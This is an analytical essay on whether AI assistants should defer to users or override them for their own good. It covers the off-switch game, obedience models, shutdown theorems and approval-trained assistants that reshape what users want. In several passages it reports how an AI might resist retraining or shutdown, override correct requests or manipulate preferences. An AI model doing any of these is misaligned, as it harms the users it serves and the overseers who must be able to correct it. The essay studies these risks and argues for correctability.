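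*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which studies emotionally vulnerable users, argues that current alignment methods treat the choice as safety versus autonomy and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. *When Robots Say No* (2025) includes an example of such a response. A supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and explain the danger, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly, which would still get the crate moved.

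*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should be a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's interests first. The paper considers critics' worry that a fiduciary would turn away a user who asks for tips on the best vape, because vaping is unhealthy. It replies that a fiduciary gives guidance and is not a moral authority, so the duty need not make the assistant overbearing.

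### A right to run one's own life

Paternalism means interfering with someone's freedom, without their consent, for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a competent adult's own good is never enough to justify coercing them, though it is a good reason to argue or plead with them. In the terms above, Mill would allow warning people but not overriding them for their own good.

Mill's argument is partly practical. Outsiders who interfere in someone's private life usually do it badly, because they know less about that life than the person living it. An AI with the heart patient's medical records may not know that the patient cares for a disabled husband and has nobody to replace her during a long recovery.

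The philosopher Gerald Dworkin doubts that such practical considerations can support a nearly absolute ban on paternalism. If interference is wrong only because it tends to make people worse off, the objection fails whenever the one interfering knows better, and that might often be true of a capable AI system with good data. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that free choice is valuable in itself, but thinks even this leaves a significant range of cases in which paternalism is justified.

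Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) describes a firmer version, in which people have a right of autonomy that paternalism violates whether or not it turns out well. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), Jonathan Parry explains that right as a right to control how others use your good, much as you control how others use your body and property. If a neighbour repaints your house without asking, you have a complaint even if you like the new colour. The heart patient would have the same kind of complaint against an AI that kept the appointment, even if the surgery went well.

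Rights can still give way to other considerations. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) describes a view defended by Daniel Groll, that paternalism between competent adults always violates a right and is to that extent wrong. This leaves open that a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong. The right is also a stronger objection to overriding someone's decision than to refusing to help with it, since a right to decide about one's own body doesn't oblige every assistant to help. This difference shrinks as people come to rely on one assistant for everything.

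Someone who wants an AI to correct people's mistakes can reply that the AI would be applying those people's own standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between correcting a person by a standard within their own outlook and correcting them by one that comes wholly from outside it. Steering someone away from a doughnut shop is internal paternalism if the reason is that she values the vegetarian cafe more, and external if the reason is that doctors value low cholesterol. The internal kind seems easier to defend, but only if the AI has her standard right. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a flourishing life: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. If the AI gets her standard wrong, the company that trained it may in effect have decided for her what a flourishing life is.

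### The off-switch game

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that an AI could predict everything a person does and still be badly wrong about what they value. Asking the person before acting is an obvious protection. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an AI whose only goal is to benefit a person has reason to ask.

The AI is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but it is unsure what $U$ is. It can act immediately. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the person allows or blocks it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the AI's incentive to wait is

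$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The first term is the average result of waiting, and the second is the best the AI can do without asking. A perfectly rational person allows every action that helps them and blocks every one that harms them. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could help or harm the person, even if it is almost sure the action will help.

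Real people can misjudge what an action is worth. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person judges it correctly with probability $q$.

- Acting unasked is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$.
- Deferring is worth $0.6 \times q \times 10 - 0.4 \times (1-q) \times 10 = 10q - 4$.

Deferring is worth 6 if the person is always right and 4 if the person is right 80% of the time. At 60%, deferring is worth the same as having the AI act unasked, and below that, deferring is worth less.

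When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI defers only to people it considers more reliable than itself. If it gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, where $p$ is at least one half, deferring is better only if the person's probability $q$ of being right is greater than $p$. An AI that is 99% confident will defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time, whether or not its confidence is justified.

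If the bad outcome is a larger loss, such as −100, acting unasked is worth −34, so the AI should not do it. Deferring is better than switching off only when $q$ is above about 0.87. If the person is less reliable than that, the AI should switch off, even if they would have said yes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for an AI whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

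$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how sharply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The incentive to wait grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how well the person's answers track their interests. It shrinks when the person often overrules the AI's best guess and the AI estimates that the stakes are high. The paper's example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge.

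Developers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, an AI that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary if people reason imperfectly, because an AI that ignores its uncertainty risks disabling its off switch.

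### Why uncertainty does not guarantee deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little human error it takes for an AI to stop deferring to people. For example, an assistant might be able to book a hotel whose value to a traveller is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the traveller always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, because the hotel has a 90% chance of being worth booking and an average value of 45 when it is. Asking becomes worse than booking without asking once more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, whether because the traveller is lying, self-deceived or misheard.

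The assistant in this example still has reason to listen, because hearing the answer would never make it worse off if it could then choose freely. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever the traveller said. Neth calls this "cold comfort", and points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare developers from specifying human values correctly. They now have to specify the AI's initial beliefs about those values correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

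Private information can have the same effect even when the person never errs. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

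| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is 1. The AI does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

If the AI could tell the person which code it had, though, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the AI can communicate everything it has observed, leaving the decision to a rational person does not lower the average payoff. This is a good argument for warnings, which give the AI's knowledge to the person who has the right to decide. But they also prove that limited communication can make an AI defer less than it would with no communication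 at all.

These results are a reason not to rely on an AI to decide for itself when to defer. If its estimate of someone's interests is wrong, a safeguard that depends on that estimate will fail too. A developer could instead make obedience a fixed rule, but that has a drawback.

### What obedience costs, and when disobedience costs more

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measured that loss in a model where a robot works for a person over many rounds. Each option $a$ has features $\phi(a)$, such as a clinic's distance and waiting time. The person gives each feature a weight, and the value of an option is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$. Only the person knows the weights $\theta$. In each round the person orders one option, usually but not always a good one, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. A blindly obedient robot always follows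 it. The alternative is a robot that infers the weights from all the orders so far, $h$, and picks the option that looks best under those weights.

The proof that inference can beat obedience is short:

1. Because value is a weighted sum, the expected value of an option is $\phi(a) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid h]$, which uses the robot's average estimate of the weights.
2. The inferring robot picks the option for which this is highest.
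3. The person's order is one of the options, so its expected value cannot be higher. On average, then, the inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round.
4. If the person never errs, any weights that fit the orders also make the latest order the best option, so the robot obeys. If the person does err, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to skip the errors, and does strictly better.

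The advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, although the robot takes longer to learn from them. It comes only from disobeying, since a robot that follows every order does exactly as well as its orders.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about, and the result can reverse when it doesn't. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book one of two clinics each month and names the first clinic 73% of the time. If the first clinic is always one point better and the other requests are slips, an assistant that always books it gains an average of 0.27 points a month over an obedient one. But perhaps the person names the second clinic only when their daughter can't drive them, and it is one point better in those months because it is on a bus route. An assistant whose model leaves out transport would still infer that the first clinic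 is always better, and it would lose an average of 0.27 points a month relative to an obedient one by overruling correct requests.

Milli and colleagues found this reversal in simulations with ten options per round. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than always obeying. Developers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

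Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that picks whichever weights make the orders most probable should follow almost any first order, since some set of weights nearly always makes the ordered action the best choice. To run the test, the robot obeys ten orders and checks whether fitting its model to each order separately would have led it to choose the same action. If the choices often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test reduced the damage from missing features and did no harm in the long run when none were missing. But it detects only one kind of error in a simple model, and an AI advising patients can be wrong in many more ways. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now developers should "err on the side of obedience".

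### Keeping an AI correctable

Suppose an AI medical assistant overestimates the benefit of surgery. If it defers to people, patients can decline its advice, and developers who notice the problem can switch it off and retrain it. If it overrides people for their own good, the error is harder to correct. The assistant would expect retraining to lead to fewer operations and so to worse health, which gives it a reason to resist.

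An AI outside medicine has the same reason to resist, since it can't achieve most goals once someone has switched it off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Developers therefore have to design for obedience to a stop command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents one approach, in which the command is part of what the person communicates, alongside their preferences about everything else.

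The correctability argument is strong, but it doesn't justify doing whatever people ask. An AI could refuse to help with a request and still let people switch it off, retrain it or do the job themselves. The argument rules out overriding people, especially those responsible for correcting the system. The argument also assumes that those people will notice the system's faults and want to fix them.

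### Harm to others, compulsion and false beliefs

An AI that does what people ask would also help someone who wanted to hurt others. Mill's principle doesn't protect such requests, because it allows force to prevent harm to others. A defender of deference can therefore accept that an AI should refuse them. But almost every choice affects somebody. If the heart patient dies, their children will grieve. Mill's answer was that such effects justify interference only when a person breaks a definite duty or creates a definite risk. He thought a police officer should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished just for being drunk. By this test, an AI should refuse to help an airline pilot hide a heart condition, but it should cancel the operation for a patient who has no such job.

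Compulsion is a harder case for doing what people ask. A smoker who wants to quit still asks for cigarettes, and it seems odd to call supplying them respect. Even Joel Feinberg, a leading opponent of paternalism, allowed an exception for choices like this. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for him, preventing people from harming themselves is a good reason for a law when their conduct is less than substantially voluntary. But an AI might stretch this exception too far. If every framing effect made a choice involuntary, hardly anyone's choices would count. It is safer for the smoker to tell the AI in advance to refuse requests for cigarettes, so that refusing is what they asked for.

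The standard case of false belief is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, so even a soft paternalist, who interferes only to make sure that people are acting voluntarily and knowingly, would hold him back. An AI can usually speak its user's language, so it can tell the heart patient that nine in ten patients are alive after five years. If the patient still wants to cancel, the false belief is no longer a reason to stop them. Deference needs an exception for when there is no time or means to explain. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that strict anti-paternalism without such an exception would sometimes require us to let people seriously harm themselves without meaning to.

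Warnings can also become a way of overriding people. An AI that mentions only the 90% figure pushes the patient towards surgery. Steering people like this while leaving every option open is called *libertarian paternalism*, and *Preferences, Paternalism, and Liberty* (2017) argues that it should be acceptable even to people firmly committed to freedom of choice. But a system that knows each user well could steer people far more precisely than a leaflet. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes an AI that infers users' motives from their behaviour, warns that authoritative wording can hide the subjective judgements behind its suggestions. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI ask questions that help people think instead of nudging them towards a chosen answer. The AI could give the heart patient both figures and ask what they most want from the next few years.

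### Wants that the AI has shaped

Deference works less well when the AI helped create what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user with health problems who tells an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Doing what she asks could mean following either instruction. Suppose also that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. If she ends up satisfied and asks for burgers, the assistant is obeying a wish that it produced.

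Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's scoring of outcomes change over time. If $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, an AI that tries to please them at every moment maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score that the person would give, in that state of mind, to the AI's action $a_t$ and the change it makes from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The AI can raise the total by changing $\theta_t$. In one example it can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further dose +100. After three steps the total is +100, so the AI should convert him.

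Scoring everything by Bob's original views would prevent this, but the same rule works badly for Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. The AI pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a fault in each.

| Whose view of the outcome counts | Main fault |
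|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Permits any influence they come to endorse |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the later person miserable |
| The views they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
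| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of views chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every view the person might come to hold, each compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The examples are invented, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, 2026) provides some evidence that the incentive is real, as it found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

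A defender of deference can reply that the problem is rewarding an AI for future approval, and that an assistant that only carries out today's request isn't pursuing that reward. This is partly right, but developers train assistants on people's approval before anyone uses them. Carroll and colleagues compare standard preference training to using the person's final view as the standard, because raters judge an answer when it may already have persuaded them. So deference in conversation is not enough if training has rewarded the AI for changing what people ask for.

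Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people state preferences about how their preferences change. When the user with health problems sets her rule about food, she could say whether a later request for a burger should count as a change of mind or as the temptation she was guarding against. The AI would then also defer to her about influences on her preferences, provided it had not shaped that answer too.

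## The case for serving considered interests or agreed standards

Defenders of deference think that once an assistant has warned the heart patient, it should do what the patient asks. Others deny that wanting something is enough to give anyone else a reason to provide it. People want most things for what they expect to get from them, so a want can depend on a false belief. It can also come from temporary panic. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences also adapt to constrained circumstances. A patient who has always had poor care, for example, may ask for very little.

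An AI that doesn't take a person's wants at face value needs another target. It could serve the person's considered preferences, or follow a standard of conduct for its job that the people it affects have agreed on.

### The patient with better information

Suppose a patient reads in a leaflet that 10% of patients die within five years of surgery, panics, and tells an AI assistant to cancel the operation. The figure is correct, but the leaflet omits that 30% of similar patients die in that time without surgery.

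The economist Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, would call the wish to cancel a manifest preference, one that shows in behaviour and may depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Harsanyi defines a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. This patient meets none of these conditions, because they don't know the 30% figure, haven't asked what happens without surgery, and are frightened. If they would choose surgery once they were calm and informed, surgery is their true preference.

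Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be their own wants, not the judgment of experts. He called this principle preference autonomy. In his view, saying that someone wants what is bad for them makes sense only if it means that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. So if the patient learned the 30% figure, calmed down, and still refused surgery because of next month's pain, refusing would be their true preference, whatever the surgeon thought.

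Harsanyi drew the distinction for a utilitarian theory, which judges societies by how well they satisfy people's preferences and so needs a rule for which preferences count. The theory defines what is good for the patient but doesn't give anyone permission to impose it.

The philosopher Peter Railton saw a problem with asking what an informed person would want. A patient who knew everything about their heart would not want another scan, because it would tell them nothing, but the actual patient might need one badly. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks what the fully informed self would want the actual self to want, if it were about to take the actual self's place. The informed self would know how much surgery frightens the patient and how well they would cope with recovery, and would allow for both.

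In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Railton uses the difference between them to argue that people's interests are facts that help explain how their lives go. Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and his fully informed self only reports this.

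If Railton is right, an AI can learn about someone's interests by looking at how similar people fared and whether they were glad of their choice, without simulating a perfect adviser. This evidence is good in the dehydration case but weaker in the heart patient's, because patients who survived surgery and are glad they had it may have cared less about pain to begin with.

### Extrapolation by a powerful AI

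In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to an AI far more capable than people. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

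The surgery example has not yet involved the wish to be a better person. Suppose our patient holds a grudge against their brother and is ashamed of it. The brother has begged them to have the operation, and they refuse partly to punish him. Yudkowsky's AI would give the grudge less weight because the patient wants to be rid of it. More information alone might not weaken the grudge.

Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation.

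- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the patient would agree as soon as they heard the 30% figure, the distance is short. If they would need years of study to agree, it is medium, and if they could never make sense of the answer, it is long.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. It is high if the patient would choose surgery after talking to one well-informed friend and refuse it after talking to another.
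- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled patient would regret the surgery if they had it and regret refusing if they didn't.

Distance, spread and muddle should all weaken the case for acting more quickly than they weaken the case for preventing something. In Yudkowsky's example, people's distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

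Yudkowsky advises ordinary helpers to mostly defer to the person they are helping. He writes that a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If the friend, Fred, says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept his answer. But Yudkowsky does not extend this advice to an AI with immense power. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would explain why a wish was deadly and then grant it anyway. An assistant that can only phone a hospital is much more like the friend than the genie, though that comparison weakens as AI systems take on more of people's affairs.

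### Whether a fully informed self is possible

These accounts all rely on a better-informed version of the person, and critics doubt that there could be one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One problem is that descriptions may not be enough to teach the informed self what each possible life is like, since a patient can read about chronic pain without knowing what it is to live with it. If the informed self instead lived through each life in turn, the first would affect how it judged the second. Someone who had first lived ten healthy years after surgery might find two quiet years at home unbearable, but might have thought them good if they had come first. Forgetting each life before starting the next would remove this effect, but the informed self would then be unable to compare the lives.

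Sobel also worries that an informed self might become so used to perfection that it would judge its ordinary counterpart better off dead. A comment on the article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that this judgement would itself be a bias, because loss aversion would make a perfected self exaggerate how bad it would be to return to ordinary life. An AI could instead have the informed self compare outcomes without treating its own condition as the reference point, and it would then recognise that a modest improvement is a large gain for the actual person. This is a good reply, but it shows that adding knowledge does not remove every bias, since someone has to decide to remove this one.

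The same commenter questions whether living through an experience is the best way to judge it. A person addicted to heroin may think it is wonderful, but their craving, however strong, is no reason to give heroin to someone who doesn't yet want it. The article proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament, so that no one mind has to absorb every life. An AI would simulate several versions of the patient, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and make trades. But another commenter asks why voting should settle conflicts within a person if it doesn't settle conflicts of value between people.

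### Whether the actual patient should listen

Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, their advice might have no authority over the person advised. Connie Rosati argues in a 1995 paper (reviewed in Norlin 1995) that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every option fully, an adviser may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. Someone without empathy may not be moved by the wishes of a more empathetic self, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them would love it. If the patient has never cared about living to an old age, advice from a self who treasures it may seem like advice from a stranger.

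Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives, because it takes a different sort of person to fully appreciate a life of close attention to others than a life of cheerful indifference. An adviser that could do both would have to be so changeable that it had no settled character from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to accounts that require complete knowledge of the options. An account based on what the patient would want after learning all they are capable of learning would largely avoid them. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A hospital can come close to these conditions by giving the patient a quiet room, both sets of figures and a day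 to think.

Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers Rosati on authority by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. A patient who feels no concern for their later years, but wishes they did, already has a reason to listen to a version of themselves who does. This answer doesn't help with a patient who has no such wish, though it is far from clear that anyone should want to change that patient's mind.

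Railton anticipated part of the difficulty. He pointed out that people can often say quite definitely how someone's desires would change if one belief changed. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting the milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change in belief might be a series of such small ones, so an AI could in principle work out step by step what a fully informed person would want. Railton admitted that this works only if the order of the steps does not matter, which he called "a big 'if'". Research on framing and anchoring suggests that the order may matter. A patient who learns the death rate before the length of recovery may end up with different preferences from one who learns the same facts in reverse.

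The objections are therefore strongest against the most ambitious idealisation, because nobody can check a prediction about what the patient would want if they knew everything. An AI can check a prediction about how the patient would react to one missing figure by telling them the figure.

### Whether there is a preference underneath

A different objection comes from economics. Having found that people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists try to work out what each person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumes a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that removing the faults would reveal the agent's preferences. They see no reason to believe in such an agent.

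In one experiment, for example, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12, while students who had been given the mug and were asked to sell it valued it at \$7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but that doesn't make either figure the correct one.

Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. Economists who want to know what Joe really prefers would ask what SuperReasoner would pick. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not determine which is better overall, he may still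 feel drawn, as Joe does, to the more prominent item, and following that feeling would break no rule of reasoning. If a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and Infante and colleagues see no useful sense in which Joe had it all along.

The surgery decision may have the same structure. Suppose the patient now knows both figures and is calm. They still lean towards surgery when the doctor talks about survival and away from it when the doctor talks about death, because the extra chance of living and the pain of recovery seem about equally important to them. There may be no underlying preference for an AI to find.

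The difference matters in practice because economists have proposed correcting patients' choices by formula. Infante and colleagues describe a method for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes its distortions of probability and its extra weight on losses. Take a treatment with an even chance of adding two healthy years or costing one. If the patient weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and we ignore the other corrections, its value to them is

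$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2.25 \times 1 = -0.125$$

so they would refuse it. Changing the 2.25 to 1 gives +0.5, and the doctor goes ahead. The correction reverses the decision. It is right only if the patient's dread of losing a year was a mistake, and nothing in the survey answers establishes that.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of this approach, replied that it needs no theory of a perfectly rational agent inside each person. If someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one, it seems safe to conclude that they would not binge if they were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered him in *On the Econ within* (2016). They acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, and they accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, customers in some energy markets often fail to pick the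 cheapest tariff even though rival suppliers sell exactly the same product.

In the sugar binge and energy tariff cases, unlike the mug case, the person's own settled aims clearly favour one option. An AI can therefore correct some choices, but not all, by the person's own standards. One method that Infante and colleagues discuss relies only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. If the patient prefers tablets to no treatment under both wordings, but the preference between tablets and surgery changes with the wording, the AI would record the first preference and leave the second open. Infante and colleagues find this method rather unhelpful for a planner who must set a policy. Unresolved preferences are less of a problem for an assistant, which can go back and ask.

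### Standards for a role

If some preferences don't exist, an AI needs a target that doesn't depend on finding them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on those standards. A tool for a narrow task would follow criteria specific to that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant is.

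Proponents of serving considered interests or agreed standards reject preferences as the basic target for several reasons. People construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and change them with time and context. Some values can't be traded off at a fixed rate, so a patient may have no answer to how many pain-free weeks are worth a year of life. Developers can't rely on correcting for known biases, because the list may omit important ones and because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone does not determine values. Consistency rules like those Rodemann and colleagues recommend are not enough either, because a perfectly consistent set of preferences can still be cruel.

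The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things that an AI could align with. The choice among them can change how a patient is treated.

| Target | What it could mean for the heart patient |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Cancel everything the patient's words cover |
| Expressed intentions | Cancel the operation but keep the check-up, which the patient didn't mean to include |
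| Revealed preferences | Infer from past choices how the patient weighs risk, and act on that |
| Informed preferences | Act on what the patient would want if they knew the 30% figure |
| Interests or wellbeing | Aim at whatever is objectively best for the patient's life |
| Values | Do what is morally right, which includes respecting the patient's consent |

Harsanyi and Railton belong in the fourth row, although Railton would say that informed preferences are a guide to the interests in the fifth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are closest to the last row, but their target covers only what people may expect of an AI doing a particular job, not morality as a whole. Gabriel also thought the hard part was finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair.

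A hospital might agree on a standard that when a patient asks to cancel an operation, its booking assistant gives them the outcome figures with and without surgery, offers a call with a nurse, and then does as the patient decides. The assistant would respond to a possible framing effect without having to know whether the patient was confused by the leaflet, interpreted it sensibly, or simply hates hospitals. A shopping assistant could follow a different rule for a cancelled order, even if the customer's reasons were just as poor.

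Standards could also change how developers use raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for failing to separate judgements about a particular norm from overall preferences. A rater who finds "90% survival" comforting will probably prefer the answer that uses it, but can still say correctly which of two answers gives both the survival and death rates. Asking this narrower question doesn't remove the rater's taste for comfort, but it greatly reduces its effect on the result.

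The proposal leaves the hardest political questions open. The hospital would have to decide whether the patient's family, the insurer and the surgeons all have a say in the standard, and what to do if they disagree. In Li's example, nurses may learn to emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may put accurate diagnosis first. Both professions accept the same broad principles, such as autonomy and justice, but averaging their views could hide this difference in priorities.

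The people who negotiate a standard also have biases. A committee may approve a rule described as saving nine patients in ten but reject the same rule described as losing one in ten. Discussion can expose such an error, but powerful members can also use it to get their way. Li cites a 2024 study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed norms for AI and arrived at rules that differed from the developers' own. This suggests that developers cannot safely guess what other people would agree to. But taking part requires time and organisation, and the communities with the least of either may be served worst by the resulting standards.

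Some of these worries concern how specific a standard is. Li distinguishes thin concepts such as "good" and "bad" from thick ones such as "honest" and "cruel", which also describe what they evaluate. An AI told to "give good advice" has to fill in nearly everything itself, and may do so from biased examples, whereas "do not frighten a patient into a decision" identifies a fault that people can look for and argue about.

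### What developers write down

AI companies already publish standards of this kind, though they write them themselves rather than negotiating them with everyone affected. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When these conflict over a legal activity that endangers only the user, it tells the model to lean towards autonomy. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, tells the assistant not to take on the job of steering the user's wellbeing. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's own longer-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision.

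Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec would both have an assistant tell the heart patient about the missing 30% figure and cancel if the patient still wanted to. They differ more on how to recognise when reliance on the model is a problem. Under Anthropic's test, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming and can reasonably depend on the model for it, but someone who has said they want to learn needs a different kind of help. This test is a modest version of serving considered preferences. Under the constitution, the model should also provide emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. The Model Spec puts more weight on the user's connections with other people, and tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

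Anthropic's test covers more kinds of reliance, but it requires the model to predict what a person would think after reflection, which brings in the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati raised. A rule against encouraging isolation is easier to check from a transcript. Neither company's text allows the model to override a user's clear decision about their own life based on its own estimate of the user's true preferences. Both texts describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may behave differently.

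### Whether written principles escape bias

Written principles have an advantage over raters' choices because they can correct errors that raters make. For example, a rule can require answers to give both survival and mortality figures. Raters who preferred whichever wording was more comforting would never have produced that rule by comparing answers.

The people who write the principles can still make systematic mistakes. A company's staff may share a profession, a country and a political outlook, and may overlook problems that none of them has faced. They also know that a strict rule could make their product less popular. Broad wording makes these influences harder to see. Almost everyone accepts principles such as "respect autonomy" and "care about wellbeing", so people disagree instead about how the model should balance them in each case.

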